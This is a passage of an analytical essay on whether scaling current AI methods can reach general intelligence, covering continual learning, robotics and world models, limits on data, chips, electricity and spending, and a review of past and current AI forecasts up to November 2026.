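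Notes can work well when the harness organizes them. Frieder's agents keep confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that outlast the context window. The system scored 75.6% on version 3's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened, and use it to plan. Their system scored 99% on the public games, which are easier than the official set, but they used a stronger model to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the better score. The Duck, a small system that was one of the first prize winners on version 3, instead deleted its oldest messages.

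Dario Amodei argued in February 2026 that a long context window might be an adequate substitute for lasting learning, since a million tokens can hold days or weeks of what a person would learn on a job. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those notes, and Patel argues that no set of notes would ever be good enough.

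I think Patel is right about the saxophone and Amodei about a lot of office work. Notes work well for knowledge that people can put into words, such as which customer prefers email, but poorly for skills that improve through thousands of small corrections, such as an editor's sense of when a paragraph drags. An ARC game lasts hours at most and has rules that fit on a page, so high scores there are weak evidence that a system could learn a job that takes a year to learn.

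### Why new learning can erase old skills

The obvious alternative is to keep training the parameters. The trouble is that a network stores many skills in the same parameters, so an adjustment for one can damage another. Take a tiny network with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, whose output is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The network first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 1, and training settles on weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Then it learns that (1, 0) should also give 1. Because the second number is zero, training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 1. The network now gets the new task right, but the old input gives 1.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would have handled both tasks, but training on the new task alone did not correct errors on the old one.

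In 1989, psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a network that had learned to add one to a number lost that ability as it learned to add two. They called this catastrophic interference. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents most of the forgetting, but for a large model that means repeating part of a very expensive training process with every update.

Changing only a few parameters takes less computation. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all the parameters, by 71% with a popular method that trains a small add-on, and by 11% when they updated only the memory slots that the new facts used most. All three methods taught it the new facts about equally well.

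In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT and ETH Zurich presented another approach. They show a model a demonstration in its context window, then train the same model to give the same kind of response without the demonstration. This makes what the model learns within a conversation last. Because the training targets are in the model's own words, the training disturbs its other skills less than copying someone else's words would. A single model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. That is encouraging, but a person learns far more skills in a year at work.

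The evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that pretrained networks forget less as the model and its pretraining data grow. Yun Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that language models forgot more as they grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. One possible reason is that the larger models started with higher scores and so had more to lose.

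Even a reliable method of continual learning would leave practical problems. Companies serve the same model to millions of people, and can't let it learn one client's secrets and repeat them to another. A model that changes every day would also need safety testing every day.

A six-month trial could settle much of the dispute by giving the same job to a human beginner and three copies of a model. One copy would have no memory of earlier weeks. Another would have notes and a long context. The third would have these too, and developers would use existing methods to train it on its experience. If the copy with only notes and a long context improves as much as the beginner, the critics are wrong that lasting change to the parameters is necessary. If only the trained copy keeps up, the strict reading is wrong for this ability, but the broad one could still be right. If all three fall behind at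 every model size, the critics are right that an ingredient is missing.

### Robots and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but fell far short of a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel easy even though they are hard. Abstract reasoning is recent, and evolution has had little time to improve it.

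The contrast is just as striking in 2026, when AI proves famous theorems but can't reliably clear a table in an unfamiliar house. Another, simpler explanation is that physical skills lack training data. People have written down a great deal of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoelace. Scaling could solve a shortage of data, but more data may not be enough if evolution found a design that today's networks lack.

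Most leading robot systems are now vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network pretrained on text and images, then train it on recordings of people operating robots so that it can turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" into movements. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. By November, a successor that also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections could make espresso drinks for 13 hours. Reinforcement learning had more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

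Researchers have found scaling laws in robotics as well. In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested robots in new rooms and on new objects. Performance followed a power law in the number of different rooms and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Guided by this result, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two new tasks in unfamiliar places.

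The company Generalist AI trained a much larger model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of manipulation, and reported in 2025 that the error in its predicted movements fell as a power law too. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Robots are short of data partly because they learn much less from each hour than children do. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a four-year-old is still better at most household tasks.

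Self-driving cars fit this pattern. No self-driving car can drive everywhere a person can, and LeCun says that fully self-driving cars don't exist. But by September 2025 Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's researchers also found that the error in predicting how traffic will move falls as a power law with training compute, based on 500,000 hours of driving. So scale and years of engineering have produced a very good driver for particular cities, but not one that can learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, as a teenager can.

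### Learned world models

LeCun's alternative is a network that learns to predict the results of actions. Its best-known published test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while he worked there. Meta first trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict abstract descriptions of missing parts of the video. It then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor of how a movement would change the description.

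When its task is to pick up a cup, the robot gets a photograph of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring it closest to the goal, then looks again and repeats. In two laboratories that weren't in the training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, an open model trained to imitate people, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts, respectively.

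That is a strong result for 62 hours of data, but the tasks were short and simple. The robot took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, needed photographs of intermediate steps for longer tasks, and performed worse when someone moved the camera. Pretraining a larger network on more video raised accuracy at recognizing what happens in videos by a few points, so this approach seems to benefit from scale too.

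Training such a system can also fail because the network may learn to describe every image in the same way, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues published in March 2026, prevents this by forcing the descriptions to spread out in a regular pattern. It has only about 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and plans up to 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models. Its tests used simulated control tasks, which are much simpler than working in a kitchen.

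Systems of the kind LeCun criticizes have begun to do some of what he says they can't. In one ARC game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to model the patrols and another to check the first one's predictions against what happened. That is a world model in LeCun's sense, but the game has fixed rules and a few thousand squares, and nobody could write a similar program to predict how a wet towel will fold.

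Both sides could test their positions by training a vision-language-action model, which learns by imitation, and a learned world model on equal amounts of robot data, then on ten times as much. Each model would be tested on unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar homes. LeCun's position would be hard to defend if the vision-language-action model kept improving until it was as reliable as a person, without a separate system for predicting results. The scaling position would be hard to defend if that model's failure rate leveled off well above a person's while the world model's kept falling. If both kept improving at the same rate, the choice of design would matter much less than either side thinks.

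## Can the inputs keep growing?

Even if scaling is enough in principle, it could stop too early for lack of text, chips, electricity, money or time. Good public text may run out first, but developers have partial substitutes. Chips and power plants take years to add, and the cost of a leading training run is growing far faster than the economy.

### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the amount of text on the public web. Google indexes about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

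Much of this text is junk, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it. But training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to about five times as much text. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore gave 2028 as their median estimate for when the data would run out, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

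LeCun's claim that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text seems to contradict this. But Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, has only about 130 trillion tokens, and perhaps 13 to 52 trillion of them are usable, so developers may have used most of the text that is easy to collect.

A shortage of text hasn't stopped progress so far. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. But the need for text keeps growing. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that uses *C* operations needs √(20*C*/6) tokens. The largest run that Epoch AI considered likely to be feasible by 2030 uses 2 × 10²⁹ operations, so it would need about 800 trillion tokens, which is more than the whole indexed web contains, including low-quality text.

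Other human data would delay a shortage only briefly. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that images and video could triple the supply, enough for about 15 more months at the old growth rate. According to Villalobos and colleagues, private messages and closed social media would add about a year and a half, but they call training on this data a grave violation of privacy.

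### Repeated text

A network trained too many times on the same text starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model developers could train with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual training method, too many repetitions raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

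Much stronger weight decay helped. It pulls the parameters toward zero during training, which discourages memorizing. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also helped. The usual recipe would need about five times as much text to match the estimated best loss with both changes. If these changes also work for leading models, they would have the same effect as nearly two years of growth in training sets. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more text, but they used only 200 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of what a leading model is trained on.

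Making the model larger doesn't make up for missing text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that a given shortage of text raises the loss of larger models more, whereas Hoffmann's formula implies that it raises the loss by the same amount at every model size. Their remedy, which also trains the model on text with random tokens hidden, helped only about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

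### Text written by models

Models can write any amount of new text, but training on it risks model collapse. Suppose a rare word appears on average once in each new collection of text. There is a 37% chance that a given collection doesn't contain it, and a model trained only on that collection never learns it. If that model writes the next collection, the word is permanently lost. Each repetition of this process removes more of what was rare in the original text, unless developers keep adding human text.

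Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. When a third of the training text was web text rephrased by a language model, training reached a given loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Used alone, rephrased text was no better than web text, and model-written textbooks were worse. The web text was unfiltered and rephrasing also cleans it up, so a developer that already filters its text carefully should expect a smaller gain. If about a third is the best share, rephrasing expands the supply of training text by only half.

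Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text can safely be used in training. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less of it, while *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that the safe share rises with model size. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) cites a theoretical result that even a small share leaves an error that more data can't remove. The experiments suggest that synthetic text usually does less harm than this theory predicts, at least in one round of training.

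Developers can improve model-written training data by checking it. If a model writes a hundred programs and developers keep only those that pass their tests, the selected programs can be better than the model's usual work. Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating a good enough training set would take about as much compute as training on it. That would double the compute needed for a run, a delay of only six months if compute grows fourfold a year. However, nobody had shown at the time that this worked for pretraining a leading model, and the method depends on a reliable check.

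### Experience

Models can also learn from the results of their own work, as in reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues think that training on this experience, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. But the gains follow a logarithmic curve, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last.

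Learning from experience mostly replaces the need for text with a need for compute. For the Go program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network. In real work, results can also be slow to arrive, and running more copies of a model doesn't speed them up. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics and programming, but it could hold models back in work that is slow or hard to check.

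### Chips, electricity and time

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a training run each input would allow by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's.

| Input | Largest possible run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million times |
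| Time, given delays between chips | 150,000 to 5 million times |

So far, growth has roughly kept to this path. The largest runs of 2024 used about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, and two years of growth at fourfold a year would bring that to 40 times. GPT-6 Astra's run used about that much, under the rough assumptions made earlier about its 100,000 processors.

**Chips.** Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and new chips to get 44% faster each year, so the computing power produced would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which collects its latest figures, puts actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

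The computing power used by the largest training runs is growing 4x a year, but the world's supply is growing only 2.5x a year, so the runs can keep to their trend only by taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. At these rates, a run that uses 5% of the chips now would need about half of them in five years. There is some room for this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But the same chips also have to serve users, whose demand seems to be growing much faster than supply.

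**Electricity.** The 2024 study projected that the power needed for a leading training run would rise from 27 megawatts to about 6 gigawatts by 2030, as much as several large power stations produce. At a constant growth rate, it would reach about 200 megawatts in late 2026. The study allowed 1.7 kilowatts for each H100 chip and its cooling, so 100,000 of these chips would draw 170 megawatts, and newer chips draw more.

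The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Electricity is affordable, since the study expects it to cost only about 40% as much as the chips even in 2030, but new supply can take years to arrive. Developers can build a gas plant in under two years, but connecting a new plant to the American grid has recently taken five years on average, and new transmission lines take about ten. Decisions made by 2026 therefore largely determine how much grid power a training run can use in 2030.

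**Time.** A longer run does more arithmetic with the same chips, but it also commits a developer to older chips and methods. Suppose the effective compute a developer can use grows tenfold a year, and a run of *T* years has to finish on a fixed date with whatever was available when it started. The result is then proportional to

*T* × 10^(−*T*)

which is highest when *T* is about five months. A full year would achieve less than two-thirds as much. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2026 at three to four months, as gw notes, so there isn't much left to gain. If progress slowed, longer runs would make more sense, but going from three and a half months to nine would add only a factor of 2.6, once.

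Delays in passing data between chips are a more distant limit. Training processes text in batches and has to finish one before starting the next, so adding chips eventually stops saving time. Epoch AI estimates that this would not stop training runs from growing until they were about 15 times the size projected for 2030. If runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach that size about two years later.

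### From one billion dollars to a hundred billion

If developers want four times as much compute for a training run each year, and better hardware provides 1.6 times as much compute per dollar over the same period, spending has to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year.

| Year | Compute | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 4 | $2.5 billion |
| 2 | 16 | $6.3 billion |
| 3 | 64 | $16 billion |
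| 4 | 256 | $39 billion |
| 5 | 1,024 | $98 billion |

The cost of the training run grows a hundredfold in about five years. Another five years at that rate would bring it to nearly $10 trillion, a sixth of what all the world's workers earn in a year.

Developers are still increasing their spending faster than this. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes the cost of serving its customers. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

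The four companies' income isn't keeping up with their investments. According to a Chinese broker's note reported in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), their cash investments rose 108% over the year while their cash from operations rose 10%. Only Microsoft still generated enough cash from its operations to cover its investments. The others can borrow or draw on savings, but not indefinitely. TheWhiteBox cites an estimate that generative AI brought in about $110 billion over 12 months and had reached a yearly rate of $175 billion. The four companies expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, mostly for AI.

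Investors have good reasons to keep funding AI. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) describes customers queuing for computing power, with orders reaching into 2028. And if AI could do even 2% of the world's paid work at current wages, that work would bring in more than $1 trillion a year. But further scaling depends on useful results arriving before investors lose patience.

### What happens when spending slows?

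Spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever, so the fourfold growth in training compute has to end. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that spending growth is already expected to slow, with investment by nine cloud companies forecast to rise 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that components are getting more expensive, so part of that money will pay for higher prices.

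A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, puts the main slowdown a little later. It forecasts training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031, at a cost of at least $50 billion a year. After that, compute for pretraining would grow not much faster than hardware gets cheaper. If improvements in capabilities have come mainly from larger budgets, progress would then slow sharply.

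The usual reply is that hardware and algorithms would keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without more investment, the compute cost of a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

To compare the two arguments, suppose general intelligence needs 1,000 times the effective compute available in 2030. The table assumes that hardware compute per dollar keeps growing 1.6-fold each year.

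| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years until 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 |
| None | 3-fold | 4.4 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 7.9 |
| None | None | 14.7 |

A halt in spending growth delays the result by less than two years if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, but by about twelve years if algorithms stop improving too.

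The reply therefore depends on the assumption that algorithms can improve without larger budgets, which is doubtful. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some methods, like the transformer, show their full advantage only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this need for scale might make progress much slower if training runs stopped growing. He also notes that AI help seems to have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic without running into a shortage of compute. He takes this as evidence against the strongest version of the worry, though a shortage could still appear later.

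The size of training runs in about 2030 matters a great deal on the strict reading, which allows no new methods. If 10,000 times GPT-4's compute is enough, general intelligence could arrive this decade, provided developers find the data. If it takes ten times that, getting there would take about 20 more months with compute growing fourfold a year, but about five more years if only hardware were improving. Someone who accepts the strict reading and expects spending to slow should therefore expect general intelligence either fairly soon or much later.

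The broad reading allows a more even spread of dates for general intelligence, because methods can keep improving into the 2030s. The indirect reading requires scaled systems to become good researchers before the money runs short. If they do, they could take over the search for better algorithms just as larger budgets stop driving progress, but they would compete with paying customers for the chips to run their experiments.

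## What each side predicted, and what experts now expect

In March 2022, Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two months later Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus quotes both in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). Both men mixed a prediction about capability (what AI would be able to do) with one about method (how developers would get there).

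Marcus was wrong about capability, since GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than GPT-3 on most tests. He was partly right about method. He had warned that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and developers did come to rely on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as size. But he had recommended combining neural networks with symbolic rules, and the leading systems are still transformers. De Freitas was right to expect fast progress. His full list of remaining work also included smarter memory and new kinds of data, so he was closer to the broad reading than his slogan suggests.

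### What opponents predicted

One of the most checkable predictions came from Yann LeCun, who told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions easily the following year. It may have read about LeCun's example, but it could also handle new versions. The prediction, as LeCun stated it, was wrong, but answering questions about tables is much easier than clearing one, which robots still struggle to do.

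Later in 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would be unable to do in 2029. Marcus listed five tasks and would lose if AI managed three:

- follow a film
- follow a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take the bet. From the vantage point of 2026, Marcus looks safest on the kitchen and least safe on the proofs.

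In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, and benchmark scores were rising faster than before. The remark was fairly accurate about OpenAI's pretraining, where loss hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025.

The 2025 article by Marcus has the same split. Its main claim, that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, was true at the time if "pure" means enlarging models and their training data. But Marcus also predicted that letting models reason for longer would help with mathematics and code but was "unlikely to work well" in the open-ended real world. AI agents have since gone from 2.5% to 41.3% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which is still less than half but far more than his prediction suggested. Marcus also predicted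 a major financial correction, "possibly soon". Investment has kept growing, but he gave no date, so that prediction is hard to refute.

Some critics have changed their minds. The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's time horizons to justify expecting AGI before 2030. In 2026 its author added a note saying, "It looks like I was wrong!"

### What supporters predicted

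The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from people who run AI companies:

- Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.
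- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast from 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years.

All of these predictions except Musk's are about what AI would do in workplaces, where adoption also depends on customers, habits and law. Success at the olympiad depended only on how capable the model was.

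Two forecasts reach their deadlines soon. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to define this forecast precisely enough to check, using Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's description of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and argued that it was unlikely to come true. Amodei's examples included proving unsolved theorems, which models now do, and writing extremely good novels, which is harder to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 has another year to come true. He also expected AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. That looks about right, since analysts now expect nine cloud companies alone to invest more than $1.5 trillion that year.

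The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has since said that 2027 was its single most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers with what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

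### Were forecasters too optimistic or too cautious?

Benjamin Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Ledger's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He checked forecasts by AI experts, the public, superforecasters (people with a very good record of predicting world events) and himself.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
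| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
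| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were already higher than most people's. The 28-year miss in the last row is the most striking because the people who made that forecast had published at leading AI conferences. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw this progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

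Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months usually took six to eighteen. The Ledger's misses are consistent with this, because it counts a prediction as wrong if it came true even slightly late.

The choice of questions explains much of the remaining difference. Todd's list covers mostly benchmarks and revenue, on which AI has done well. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now were right. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 was probably too high.

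Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI passed three hours in April. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. On the simple curve used earlier, METR's November result of up to 27 hours at 50% success implies nearly 7 hours at 80%. The comparison is rough because METR used newer tasks, but the experts' date looks about three years too late.

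These records show that supporters have been better at predicting capability, to within about a year. They provide much less evidence about method, because people who forecast FrontierMath scores did not have to specify whether larger models or new training would produce them.

### The survey in which 76% doubted scaling

In a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community and found that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

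Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of a much smaller group than 475. If 31% also answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 110 people.

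Of the respondents who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic, would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. That is close to Marcus's position, and few people at the leading developers would agree with it.

The question mainly tested the strict reading. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, but "scaling up" suggests making them larger without changing them much. Demis Hassabis, who thinks scaling needs one or two more breakthroughs, could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who expects AI agents to discover the missing methods. TechSpot narrowed the wording further, reporting researchers' doubts about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models". The question didn't cover dates, though the result is often quoted as if three-quarters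 of experts thought AGI was far off.

Researchers also answered when reasoning models were new or not yet available, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. No later survey seems to have repeated the question, so we don't know how many would give the same answer now.

In other surveys, respondents estimate dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier. Respondents gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027. Sarma and colleagues point out that rewording such a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change between the two surveys.

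In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. They say this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The 2054 forecast for mathematics supports their objection. They are less critical of the AAAI survey, which asked researchers to assess their own field. Researchers probably know more about what current methods lack than about when somebody will fill those gaps.

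### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 10 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

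The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, expected coding to be fully automated by late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his revised estimate at mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported little further change, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

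METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed their minds. They calculate from it that AI help has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it used to be. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
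| Extend the speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last of these, Lifland and colleagues run a simulation of AI progress many times with different assumptions, then discard the runs in which AI help doesn't reach 1.7 by November 2026. This works if the simulation is sound and only some of its inputs were wrong. But the model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so its structure may also be wrong, and the few runs that match could then be misleading. They tried to find out where their model had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

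The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company, Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report, also stresses that AI's 80% share of the speed-up is only METR's guess. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, AI help would account for a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues try out as a figure for May. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic mostly caught up on reinforcement learning, AI help may have contributed little to the speed-up.

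Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. Mowshowitz also thinks many of these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own pace.

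Some other forecasters have also moved their dates closer, but their new dates are still later. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that notes can replace lasting learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on the indirect reading. Scaling and steady improvements in method would produce a superhuman AI researcher, but AI would need that researcher's discoveries to outperform experts at everything.

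If OpenAI's capability scores are still on their old trend in mid-2027, the case for expecting a superhuman AI researcher that year will be much weaker.
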